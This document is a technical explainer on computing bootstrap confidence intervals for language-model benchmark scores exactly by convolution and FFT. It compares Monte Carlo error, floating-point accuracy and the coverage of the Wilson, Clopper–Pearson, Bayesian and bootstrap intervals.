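Direct convolution of two arrays of length *L* takes *L*² multiplications, one for each pair of entries. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) reduces the number of operations to roughly a multiple of *L* log *L*.

The method represents each distribution as a polynomial whose coefficients are the probabilities, so convolving two distributions means multiplying their polynomials. The values of a polynomial of degree *N* at any *N* + 1 different points determine its coefficients. A program can therefore evaluate both polynomials at enough points, multiply their values at each point, and convert the products back into coefficients. The FFT uses points spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane. Many intermediate calculations coincide at these points, which makes the conversion fast in both directions.

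The transform must have at least as many points as there are possible totals. With fewer, the probabilities of the largest totals wrap around to the start of the array. For example, four right-or-wrong items have five possible totals, so a four-point transform would add the probability of four successes to the probability of none.

When the items have different success rates, the program can merge single items into pairs by convolution, then pairs into groups of four, and so on until one distribution remains. Every round handles arrays with a combined length of about *N*, so it takes about *N* log *N* operations. There are about log *N* rounds, so the total is proportional to *N*(log *N*)². *A simple and fast method for computing the Poisson binomial distribution function* (Biscarri, Zhao and Brunner, 2018) describes both the direct algorithm and this merging method.

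Alternatively, the program can evaluate each item's factor, (1 − *p*) + *pu*, at every point, multiply the *N* values at each point, and convert back once at the end. This generally takes about *N*² multiplications. It takes far fewer when many items share a success rate, because the program can raise one factor to a power instead of multiplying copies of it. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (2026) uses an FFT in such a case, where the sums contain only two kinds of random variable, and the calculation takes time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* experimental subjects.

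Question resampling is simpler still, because all *N* draws come from the same distribution. The program transforms that distribution once, raises each transformed value to the *N*-th power, and converts back. It can also avoid powers of complex numbers by repeatedly convolving a distribution with itself, which gives the distributions for 2, 4, 8 and more draws, and then combining the ones it needs. *Accelerating Probabilistic Response-Time Analysis* (2025) applies this method to the running times of computer tasks and gives the example of 13 draws, which combines the distributions for 8, 4 and 1. For 500 draws, this method needs 13 convolutions instead of 499.

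The table compares how the work grows when the total can be any whole number from 0 to *N*. The counts for the two Fourier methods leave out constant factors, which can be large enough to make direct addition faster on small benchmarks.

| Method | Work grows like | *N* = 500 | *N* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct addition, one item at a time | *N*²/2 | 125,000 | 5 billion |
| Merging in halves by FFT | *N*(log₂ *N*)² | 40,000 | 28 million |
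| Transform, *N*-th power and inverse, for identical draws | *N* log₂ *N* | 4,500 | 1.7 million |

Few evaluators need to write this code themselves, because Junge maintains an R package that implements several algorithms for the Poisson binomial distribution and its generalised form.

### Partial credit and the common grid

Every method so far stores the probability of each total in an array, so all the scores must be multiples of a common step. Partial credit in tenths is fine because the evaluator can count in tenths, which puts the total for 500 items between 0 and 5,000. Direct addition then takes about 14 million multiplications if every item can receive any of the eleven scores.

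The grid step gets smaller when items are marked on different scales. Items marked out of 3 and out of 4 fit on a grid of twelfths, but items marked out of 7, 11 and 13 need steps of 1/1001. With 500 items, that gives about half a million possible totals, which is slow for direct convolution but still easy with an FFT.

Arbitrary real scores may have no common step. Suppose three right-or-wrong items carry weights of 1, √2 and √3. Each of the eight patterns of success and failure gives a different total, so convolution cannot merge any of them, and *N* such items would have 2^*N* totals. Rodríguez-Aldavero and García-Ripoll (2026) study sums of this kind in *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions*. Such sums arise when a bank adds up possible losses on loans of different sizes. They note that convolving one term at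 a time is exact, but the computation required depends on the number of possible totals, which grows exponentially when the weights have no common step.

### How hard is the exact problem?

Bertsimas and Sturt (2020), in *Computation of Exact Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, investigated whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. They studied the average of *n* draws with replacement from *n* recorded whole numbers. Let *G*(*α*) be the share of all *n*^*n* ordered resamples whose average is at most *α*, and let *H*(*β*) be the smallest *α* for which *G*(*α*) is at least *β*. The usual percentile interval runs from *H*(0.025) to *H*(0.975). They proved that computing either *G*(*α*) or *H*(*β*) exactly is #P-hard.

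The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as counting the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a given target. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. If any #P-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, then P would equal NP.

Bertsimas and Sturt prove the result by turning the subset-counting problem into a bootstrap problem. Given *n* weights and a target, they construct a data set of 2*n* + 1 numbers, consisting of a single zero and, for each weight, two very large numbers that differ by that weight. The leading digits ensure that a resample can reach the corresponding bootstrap target only if it contains exactly one number from each pair and *n* + 1 zeros. Each such resample represents a subset of the original weights, and every subset appears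 in the same known number of orders. A method for counting the resamples with a given total would therefore solve the original problem, since dividing that count by the number of orders gives the number of subsets.

With 50 weights and a target of 1,000, this construction needs numbers with more than 340 digits. The theorem therefore rules out (unless P = NP) a fast exact method that works for every possible data set, including those whose values need more digits as the sample grows. It doesn't mean the computation is hard for ordinary benchmark scores. If every item is scored from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, the number of possible totals grows only in proportion to *N*.

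Bertsimas and Sturt give an exact algorithm whose running time reflects this distinction. It needs about *n*² × *z* bit operations, up to logarithmic factors, where *z* is the largest number in the data. Like the methods above, it raises a polynomial to the *n*-th power, but it uses only whole numbers, so it makes no rounding errors. It replaces the placeholder *u* with a large power of two, which packs the polynomial into one integer. It then raises that integer to the *n*-th power and reads the coefficients from successive blocks of the result's binary digits.

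The same trick works in decimal. In the four-item example, the item averages were 1, 2, 3 and 4 quarters. Subtracting one quarter from each gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the polynomial is 1 + *u* + *u*² + *u*³. Setting *u* = 1,000 turns it into the number 1,001,001,001, and the fourth power of that number is

1,004,010,020,031,040,044,040,031,020,010,004,001.

Each group of three digits is the number of resamples with a particular total. The middle group, 044, matches the 44 resamples already counted for the observed score of 62.5%.

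Exact whole-number arithmetic takes more memory because the counts can be as large as *n*^*n*. With 1,200 observations, the program must reserve about 12,000 bits for each count, while ordinary floating-point arithmetic uses 64. On a 2.4 GHz processor, Bertsimas and Sturt calculated the exact distribution in under five minutes for more than 1,200 observations when the values went up to 1,000, and for more than 400 when they went up to 10,000. A general program for counting whole-number solutions took 466 seconds with 20 observations and over an hour with 30.

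They also designed an approximation algorithm for positive data with many digits. It counts the partial resamples whose total is below each of a series of thresholds, which grow by a small constant ratio. After every draw it rounds down to the nearest threshold, and the ratio is small enough that the final percentile lies between the exact value and 1 + *ε* times that value, for a chosen *ε*. The running time grows like *n*⁴/*ε* times the number of digits in the largest value, again up to logarithmic factors. In their timing tests it took minutes for up to 300 observations, with *ε* set to 0.1 or 0.2. These settings would be too coarse for most leaderboards, because with *ε* = 0.1 the guarantee allows an exact endpoint of 60% to come out as 66%.

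To show why exact computation can matter, Bertsimas and Sturt used a data set of 81 numbers that included many 1s and a few values slightly above 1,000. The exact 2.5th percentile of the bootstrap distribution was about 37.08. They also estimated this percentile by simulation 100 times, with a million resamples each time, and more than a quarter of the estimates were below 25.

The example is unusually sensitive to simulation error. With seven large values among the 81, a resample contains at most two of them with probability 0.0249, just under the 0.025 that defines the percentile. A tiny error in the estimated probability can therefore move the endpoint across the wide gap between resamples with two large values and those with three. The average of 81 right-or-wrong items can't have such gaps, because neighbouring possible scores are only 1/81 apart.

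### Rounding scores to a grid

For benchmark scores without a common step, the simplest remedy is to round every score to the nearest multiple of some small width *d*. No score then moves by more than *d*/2. If *x*ᵢ is an original score and *y*ᵢ is its rounded value, the averages of *N* scores satisfy

|average of *y*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ| ≤ (1/*N*) Σ|*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *d*/2.

This holds for every resample, so each percentile of the bootstrap distribution also moves by at most *d*/2. The error is usually much smaller because some scores round up while others round down.

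For scores between 0 and 1, a grid width of 0.001 keeps each endpoint within 0.05 percentage points of its exact value. A benchmark of 500 items then has 500,001 possible totals, which fit in an FFT with 524,288 points. Rodríguez-Aldavero and García-Ripoll put the limit for ordinary Fourier methods on standard hardware at 2²⁴, or about 17 million, points. With 500 items, that would allow a grid width of about 0.00003 and an error of at most 0.0015 percentage points. The hardness theorem concerns exact answers, so an evaluator can still get an interval that is correct to every published digit in almost all cases.

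Rounding needs more care when the evaluator wants the probability of reaching a fixed pass mark, because it can lift an average from just below the mark to just above it. With few items, that one average may have a noticeable probability. Clark and Warr's lower and upper bounds are safer here.

### Pitschel's Fourier method

*Deterministic bootstrapping for a class of bootstrap methods* (Pitschel, 2019) approximates the distribution without rounding individual scores. For each of *F* frequencies, its program calculates a complex exponential of every recorded score and averages the results. It then multiplies these averages over all the draws, which means raising each to the *N*-th power when the statistic is a plain mean. An inverse FFT then gives approximate probabilities for *F* equally spaced intervals. With 500 items and 10,000 frequencies, the main step takes about five million complex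 multiplications.

His numerical example draws five values from a sample of 20, which allows up to 3.2 million different sums. The program summarised their distribution with 1,000 intervals and also with 40.

The original version can fail on data that lie on a grid, as most benchmark scores do. If the possible totals coincide with the program's grid, the inverse FFT gives the correct probability *p* for each one, but a final adjustment then changes it to 2*p* − 1/*F*. Pitschel (2019), in *Efficient computation of the cumulative distribution function of a linear mixture*, recognised that errors could accumulate when the possible totals are regularly spaced, and corrected the method by multiplying each transformed value by a suitable factor before the inversion.

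He also proved that the corrected cumulative probabilities converge to the exact ones everywhere except at the jumps, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*F*. With the constant he derived for a normal distribution, the error bound for 10,000 frequencies is about 0.016, which is large compared with the 0.025 in each tail of a 95% interval. He warned that the constant can be excessive for regularly spaced data, but still considered 1,000 frequencies, or 10,000 in some applications, sufficient in practice for computing percentiles. For benchmark scores, rounding to a grid and using an ordinary FFT is easier to justify, because the evaluator can choose the error bound in advance and state it in percentage points.

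### Scores that depend on several totals

The amount of computation grows much faster when a statistic depends on more than one sum from the same resample. A correlation, for example, depends on five: the sums of the two variables, of their squares and of their product. The program must track the joint distribution of these sums on a five-dimensional grid.

Hasegawa (2026), in *Bootstrap p-values without Monte Carlo error for light-tailed data*, used about 73 grid points per dimension, which gives roughly two billion entries for five sums. The full grid took 90 seconds and 39 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics processor, and a sixth sum would have required 3.1 terabytes. To avoid computing the full grid, Hasegawa compressed the transform into a tensor train, a chain of small tables whose product approximates the large one. This took about a second for five sums and 3.5 seconds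 for six. The compression introduces its own non-random error. In a stress test on small samples, this error exceeded 1% in 12 of 22 cases, and the program flagged all 12 as failures.

### Floating-point accuracy

Most programs store probabilities as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, and round the result of almost every operation. How much this rounding matters depends on the algorithm and on how small the probability is.

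Direct addition only multiplies and adds numbers that are zero or positive. Because it never subtracts nearly equal numbers, each rounding error stays small relative to the result, even when the result is tiny. *A Fast and Accurate Numerical Method for the Left Tail of Sums* (Ben Rached, Hoel and Meo, 2024) proves a bound on the relative rounding error for direct convolution of identically distributed variables. For 500 variables on a grid of 2,000 points, the bound is about 4 parts in 10 billion.

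An FFT calculates each probability by adding and subtracting much larger terms that nearly cancel. Ben Rached and colleagues could therefore bound only the FFT's absolute error, which is about the same size for every entry in the array. An error of 10⁻¹⁷ is harmless in a probability of 0.1, but it is 1,000 times as large as a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and can make the computed value negative.

Peres, Lee and Keich (2020), in *Exactly computing the tail of the Poisson-Binomial Distribution*, address this with an exponential shift. The program gives every success an extra weight *w*, which changes an item's success rate from *p* to *pw*/(1 − *p* + *pw*). It chooses *w* so that the total of interest becomes a typical result instead of a rare one, and runs the FFT with the altered rates. It then recovers the original probability of *t* successes by multiplying the altered probability by

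Π(1 − *p*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ*w*) / *w*^*t*,

where the product runs over all the items.

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.5 on each of 100 items, and the evaluator wants the probability of exactly 90 successes. That probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and rounding errors in a plain FFT could be larger than that. With *w* = 9, the success rate becomes 0.9 and the probability of 90 successes becomes 0.132, which the FFT can calculate to many digits. Multiplying by 5¹⁰⁰/9⁹⁰, or about 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶, gives the original probability with nearly the same relative accuracy.

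Very small probabilities matter when researchers carry out many tests at once. In Hasegawa's example, they test all of the roughly half a million pairs among 1,000 variables for correlation, and a standard correction for multiple testing lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 10⁻⁷. Compressing a transform into a tensor train also controls only the absolute error, so Hasegawa applies a similar shift. Without it, the calculated value for a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ was 27% too low. Hasegawa also points out that at 10⁻¹⁰ the ideal bootstrap p-value may be far from the true one, so computing such a small value accurately isn't enough to make it trustworthy.

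A 95% interval depends only on where the cumulative probability passes 0.025 and 0.975. If an FFT made an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in each of half a million entries, all in the same direction, the cumulative probability would be wrong by 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This could change an endpoint only if the exact cumulative probability were that close to one of the two cutoffs. A plain FFT is just as safe for a single test at the 5% level.

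## How much error does Monte Carlo resampling add, and how many resamples are enough?

Rounding errors in a convolution are far too small to change a published interval. Random resampling adds a much larger error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of resamples, so halving it takes four times as many resamples. Ten thousand are still enough for most benchmark intervals. The error is serious mainly when a conclusion depends on very small probabilities.

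### Standard errors and interval endpoints

Each of the *B* resamples gives one score, drawn independently from the ideal bootstrap distribution. Standard formulas therefore describe how far the standard deviation and percentiles of these scores are likely to be from that distribution's exact values.

The bootstrap standard error is the standard deviation of the resampled scores. If the ideal distribution is close to normal, the variance of *B* draws has a typical relative error of √(2/*B*). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the relative error of the standard error is about

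½ × √(2/*B*) = 1/√(2*B*).

This comes to 2.2% for 1,000 resamples and 0.7% for 10,000.

The endpoints of a percentile interval are less stable, because few resamples fall near them. Let *x* be the exact 2.5th percentile. The share of resamples at or below *x* has a standard deviation of √(0.025 × 0.975/*B*), or 0.156/√*B*. Dividing by the height of the probability curve at *x* converts this error in probability into an error in the score. A normal curve with standard deviation *σ* has a height of 0.0584/*σ* at that point, so the endpoint has a Monte Carlo error of about

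(0.156/√*B*) ÷ (0.0584/*σ*) = 2.67*σ*/√*B*,

where *σ* is the bootstrap standard error. An evaluator who instead reports the score plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors gets an error of 1.39*σ*/√*B* in each endpoint, about half as large, but has to assume that the distribution is close to normal.

When the distribution is skewed, the two endpoints of a percentile interval have different Monte Carlo errors. Hesterberg resampled 23 telephone repair times, a few of them very long, and got a 95% percentile interval for the average from 10.09 to 25.40. To estimate the Monte Carlo error, he treated the 10,000 resampled averages as data and resampled them. The estimated error was 0.066 for the lower endpoint and 0.141 for the upper one, while the normal formula gives about 0.106 for both. The upper endpoint has the larger error because the resampled averages are sparser in the long upper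 tail.

### A benchmark of 500 items

Suppose a model solves half of 500 items in a single run. The standard error under question resampling is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 percentage points. The two formulas give the following typical errors.

| Resamples (*B*) | Relative error of the standard error | Error of a 95% endpoint, in points | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% | 0.42 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 500,000 |
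| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 50 million |

With 1,000 resamples, the endpoint typically moves by about one item, or 0.2 points, from one simulation to the next. The exact lower endpoint is 228 items, or 45.6%. A program that takes the 2.5th percentile of 1,000 resampled scores returns this value only about 40% of the time. With 10,000 resamples, it returns this value about 89% of the time, and when it misses, it is usually off by one item.

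Generating 10,000 resamples takes 5 million draws, about 40 times the 125,000 updates that direct convolution needs. Using 250 resamples would make the counts equal, but the simulated endpoint would then have an error of 0.38 points. This comparison slightly favors convolution, because an evaluator with a single run could draw each resampled total directly from a binomial distribution. A laptop can make 5 million draws in a fraction of a second, so computing time alone is rarely a reason to avoid simulation.

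The closed-form standard error requires neither convolution nor resampling. The 95% interval based on it, 50 ± 1.96 × 2.24, runs from 45.6% to 54.4% and matches the exact percentile interval to a tenth of a percentage point.

### How many resamples to draw

Hesterberg calls the ideal bootstrap distribution the theoretical or exhaustive bootstrap, to distinguish it from its Monte Carlo implementation. He reports that in 1993 Efron considered 200 resamples, or even 25, enough to estimate a standard error and 1,000 enough for a confidence interval.

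That older advice was based on comparing the simulation error with the variation from the original sample. In the 500-item example, drawing new items would move the lower endpoint by about 2.236 points even with no simulation error. Simulating the endpoint with 1,000 resamples raises this only to 2.244 points, so 1,000 are plenty by this standard.

Hesterberg prefers to treat the data as given, and argues that two people who analyse the same data should get nearly the same answer, because data are valuable and computer time is cheap. If two evaluators each draw 1,000 resamples from the same 500 results, their lower endpoints typically differ by 0.27 points, which is more than one item is worth. Using fewer resamples doesn't necessarily worsen an interval's coverage, since intervals that are too short can balance those that are too long. Hesterberg compares this to flipping a coin to decide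 whether to report a 96% or a 94% interval.

He turns this into a number by requiring a 95% chance that the simulated probability below the exact 2.5th percentile lies between 2.25% and 2.75%. This means that

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/*B*) ≤ 0.0025,

which gives *B* ≥ 14,982, or about 15,000. For an interval that uses only the bootstrap standard error, a similar calculation gives about 5,000. He recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline.

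The number of resamples needed also depends on how precisely an evaluator reports the endpoint. To keep the endpoint's typical error below *δ*, the evaluator needs about (2.67*σ*/*δ*)² resamples. For an error of 0.01 points on the 500-item benchmark, this is about 357,000 resamples, or 178 million draws. With an exact calculation, the evaluator doesn't need to choose *B* or record a random seed.

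### Defaults in evaluation software

The *Entry Points* page of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program that runs language models on many standard benchmarks, gives a default of 100,000 bootstrap iterations. The program uses them only for summaries other than means, such as medians, F1 scores and the BLEU score for translations. For a plain average such as accuracy, the code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* computes the standard error as the sample standard deviation divided by √*N*. Setting the number of iterations to zero to save time removes all the standard errors, including those that need no resampling.

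Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, draws 1,000 resamples by default for both its bootstrap standard error and its optional percentile interval, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. Its ordinary accuracy scorers report a closed-form standard error instead, and its standard interval function also uses a formula unless the evaluator asks for a bootstrap. For right-or-wrong scores, UK AISI's guide *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions. Evaluators who choose the bootstrap can raise the number of resamples by changing one argument.

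Researchers also bootstrap plain accuracies when a formula would suffice. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 resamples for each accuracy. For the unmodified model, it reports 30.30 ± 1.26% on 5,000 mathematics problems and 33.89 ± 2.50% on 1,319 school-level word problems. The closed-form half-widths are 1.27 and 2.55 points, which differ from the bootstrap values by less than one item's contribution to the accuracy.

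They also tested the model on 45 difficult science questions, where it scored 22.2 ± 13.33%. Each question is worth 2.2 points, so 13.33 points is six questions. The score implies ten correct answers, for which the exact percentile interval runs from 5 to 16 correct, or from 11.1% to 35.6%. The published half-width matches the distance from the score to the upper endpoint, but the lower endpoint is only five questions away. With this test, 10,000 resamples would give both exact endpoints about 99% of the time, because the possible scores are so far apart that a small error in probability seldom changes which one is the percentile.

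### Small p-values and many tests

A simulated p-value is usually calculated as (*c* + 1)/(*B* + 1), where *c* is the number of the *B* resamples that are at least as extreme as the observed result. It cannot be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), however strong the evidence. This limit matters when a correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold.

Scavino Alfaro (2026) ran into this problem in a quantum computing study, *Decision-aware validation of zero-noise extrapolation in QAOA optimization landscapes*. Scavino Alfaro simulated a technique for reducing the effect of hardware noise to find out when it made measurements more accurate but led to worse choices of settings. The main comparison covered 540 conditions with 30 repetitions each. The original plan was to draw 10,000 resamples for each condition, bootstrap the median effects, and correct for the number of tests.

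Holm's correction first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/540, or about 0.0000926, and if that p-value is larger, no condition passes. With 10,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, so no condition could have passed. Scavino Alfaro then calculated the bootstrap distribution of the median exactly, using a formula based on how many draws fall below, at and above each recorded value. The number of conditions that passed rose from 0 to 14.

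The number of significant conditions hardly changed under two other corrections, which control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those declared significant. It went from 39 to 40 under Benjamini–Hochberg and stayed at 15 under the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli. Both methods compare the *i*-th smallest p-value with a threshold proportional to *i*, so conditions tied at the minimum p-value can pass together. With 540 tests, two tied conditions are enough for Benjamini–Hochberg and eight for Benjamini–Yekutieli.

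Scavino Alfaro points out that exact calculation removes only the Monte Carlo error and that these bootstrap probabilities need not be valid p-values, so the 14 conditions are not all established findings. The study's main analysis instead used a test that counts how many repetitions went in each direction, and four conditions passed Holm's correction.

The same limit can affect a leaderboard that compares every pair of models. With 10,000 resamples and Holm's method, no pair can be found significantly different once there are more than 500 tests, and 33 models make 528 pairs. With 1,000 resamples, the maximum is 50 tests, and 11 models make 55 pairs.

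Drawing only enough resamples to reach the significance threshold gives imprecise p-values near it. For 540 tests, 10,799 resamples would make the smallest possible p-value equal to the threshold of 0.05/540, but a probability that small would be estimated from about one extreme resample. With *B* resamples, a simulated probability *p* has a relative standard error of about √((1 − *p*)/(*pB*)). Meeting Hesterberg's standard of a 95% chance of being within 10% of the true value would take about 4.1 million resamples at this threshold, or about 2 billion draws for a 500-item benchmark. Direct convolution needs no more work for a small probability than for a large one.

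### Resamples are not extra runs

Extra resamples add no information about the model. In *Benchmaxxing Series*, the blogger cstorm125 (2026) used simulated data to show what can go wrong when evaluators treat resamples as new data. The simulation had 4,000 questions and eight runs per model. The average model always solved 42% of the questions, never solved 28%, and had success rates between 20% and 80% on the rest. From the same results, cstorm125 calculated three 95% intervals, each with 30 resamples.

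| What the evaluator resamples | Standard error | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with their eight-run averages | Standard deviation of the resampled scores | 1.58 |
| One attempt at each original question | Standard deviation of the resampled scores | 0.81 |
| One attempt at each original question | The same, divided by √30 | 0.12 |

The drop from 1.58 to 0.81 occurs because the target changes from the eight-run average on new questions of the same kind to a single new run on the same questions. Both calculations are legitimate, but, as cstorm125 stresses, the narrower interval can't support a claim that a model has become better at a language or subject in general.

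Part of this drop is also simulation error. A standard error estimated from only 30 resamples has a relative error of 1/√60, or about 13%. The success rates in the simulation imply an ideal half-width of about 1.34 points for question resampling, so the reported 1.58 is about 18% too wide.

The drop from 0.81 to 0.12 is a mistake. The standard deviation of the resampled scores already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by √*B* gives the Monte Carlo error of their average, which Hesterberg uses when he estimates a statistic's bias. For a benchmark average, the resampled scores centre on the recorded score, which the evaluator already knows exactly. The result can therefore be made as small as the evaluator likes by drawing more resamples. (Here the ratio is not exactly √30 because cstorm125 drew new resamples for each interval.)

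To measure the effect, cstorm125 compared two identical models on 2,000 simulated benchmarks. Dividing by √30 produced a significant difference 40.2% of the time, whereas a valid test at the 5% level would do so about 5% of the time. This happens because the difference between the models' eight-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.20 points by chance alone, but the faulty interval for that difference extends only 0.19 points on either side. More resamples make the problem worse, and with 1,000 instead of 30, the false-positive rate would be about 87%.

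Dividing by √30 is correct for 30 real, independent runs when the target is the expected score on the same questions. In the simulation, 30 such runs gave half-widths of 0.12 to 0.13 points, almost the same as the faulty interval's, but the false-positive rate was only 6.1%. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed note in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) that evaluators can generate more model outputs at any time and fairly cheaply, whereas a medical researcher cannot make a patient develop a disease again.

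The number of real runs also limits how well an evaluator can measure run-to-run variation. The standard deviation of *k* run scores has a relative error of about 1/√(2(*k* − 1)), which is 27% for eight runs. In 200 repetitions of cstorm125's simulation, where the true value was 0.41 points, the middle 90% of these estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.58. *BC-Bench* resamples five run scores 10,000 times, so the relative error from the number of runs is about 35%, while the resampling adds less than 1%.

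## Does removing simulation error make the confidence interval right?

Convolution removes the Monte Carlo error from a bootstrap interval but leaves the plug-in error, which is usually larger when there are few items or few runs. An exactly computed 95% interval can therefore still miss the true value much more than 5% of the time.

### Two meanings of "exact"

Statisticians use the word "exact" for two different properties. Convolution is exact because it computes the bootstrap distribution itself rather than an estimate of it. In the statistical literature on proportions, an exact confidence interval is one whose coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true success rate. The most widely used is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934.

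Suppose a model solves all 20 items of a benchmark in a single run. Every resample then contains 20 successes, so the exact bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%, and more resamples would not widen it. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

The lower Clopper–Pearson limit is the accuracy at which the probability of scoring at least as high as the observed score is 2.5%. The upper limit is the accuracy at which the probability of scoring at least as low is 2.5%. For a perfect score on 20 questions, the lower limit solves *p*²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%, and the upper limit is 100%. Both methods use binomial probabilities, but the bootstrap uses only those for the observed accuracy, while the Clopper–Pearson interval includes every accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed score.

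With 20 items there are only 21 possible scores, so no method can have exactly 95% coverage at every accuracy, and a method that guarantees at least 95% must usually exceed it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra interval length and sample size this guarantee requires, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals anyway. The guarantee also assumes independent trials with a common success rate, which fits one attempt at each of *N* randomly drawn items but not repeated attempts at the same items.

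### Simulated benchmarks with known accuracy

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true accuracy, which only a simulation provides. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 simulated benchmarks in all. They built intervals by five methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. The bootstrap intervals used 10,000 resamples.

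The normal approximation and the bootstrap both fell well short of the stated coverage on small benchmarks, and other methods reached the same coverage as these two with narrower intervals. The Wilson interval, which contains the accuracies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, did well at every benchmark size. The Clopper–Pearson interval reached the stated coverage but was wider than necessary.

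The fifth method, a Bayesian analysis, starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy is before the results are known, and uses the results to update it to a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Bowyer and colleagues used a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all accuracies as equally plausible. After *s* successes in *N* attempts, the posterior is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *N* − *s*), and standard software can compute its percentiles without simulation.

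These intervals had excellent coverage in the main experiment, but that was almost guaranteed because the true accuracies were drawn from the same distribution as the prior. Credible intervals then have the stated coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues ran a better test in additional experiments, where they drew the accuracies from narrower distributions. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on the smallest benchmarks, but this error shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew. The results were much the same when the true accuracy was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%.

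### What exact convolution could have repaired

Simulation error caused almost none of the bootstrap's failure in these experiments. When true accuracies are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of successes from 0 to *N* is equally likely, so the model gets everything right or everything wrong with probability 2/(*N* + 1). In both cases the bootstrap interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. Average coverage therefore can't exceed 1 − 2/(*N* + 1), whatever confidence level the evaluator chooses.

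| Items (*N*) | Chance of a perfect or zero score | Highest possible average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 30 | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 98.0% |

With three items, the exact 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 100% if the model solves one or two of them, and has zero width if it solves none or all, so on average it covers the true accuracy exactly 50% of the time. With ten items, the exact interval's average coverage is 78%.

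Exact computation would have changed a few endpoints. If a model solves three items out of ten, a resample contains no successes with probability 0.7¹⁰ = 0.0282, which is just above 0.025, so the exact lower endpoint is 0%. Even with 10,000 resamples, about one simulation in 40 would put it at 10%. Convolution would give the correct endpoint in such cases, but they explain very little of the 17-point shortfall.

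The next table compares the methods on a 20-item benchmark for a model whose true accuracy is 95%. The last column shows the total binomial probability of the scores whose intervals contain 95%.

| Method | 95% interval after 20 out of 20 | Coverage at a true accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, computed exactly | 100% to 100% | 63.9% |
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 92.5% |
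| Bayesian, flat prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 98.4% |
| Bootstrap with one success and one failure added | 86.4% to 100% | 99.7% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true accuracy slightly less than 95% of the time here, which can happen because neither guarantees 95% coverage at every accuracy. The bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals miss the true accuracy mainly because the model gets a perfect score with probability 0.36.

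The last row shows a correction that Anglin (2026) proposes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* for small samples with high scores. The evaluator adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, then resamples *N* + 2 results as usual. In simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%, this correction kept coverage at or above 95%, while the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% when the true rate was 95%. The corrected distribution is also binomial, so an evaluator can compute it exactly. For 20 successes out of 20, it is Binomial(22, 21/22).

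Arawjo (2026) gives similar advice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after testing many kinds of interval on synthetic scores and on random subsets of recorded benchmark results, with 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases. A variant called the smooth bootstrap reached the stated coverage for continuous and graded scores, but became too wide as the number of items grew. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single average of right-or-wrong scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

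### Clustered questions

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. Each benchmark had 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups of five questions. The model's success rate varied from group to group around its overall accuracy. In a typical case, two answers in the same group had a correlation of about one half, which makes the variance of the score three times as large as it would be with independent answers.

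The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and ordinary Bayesian intervals assume independent answers, so they were too narrow, and the Clopper–Pearson coverage guarantee no longer held. Bowyer and colleagues also tried a normal interval with clustered standard errors (a correction for correlation within groups) and a bootstrap that redraws whole groups. Both fell short of the stated coverage when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size.

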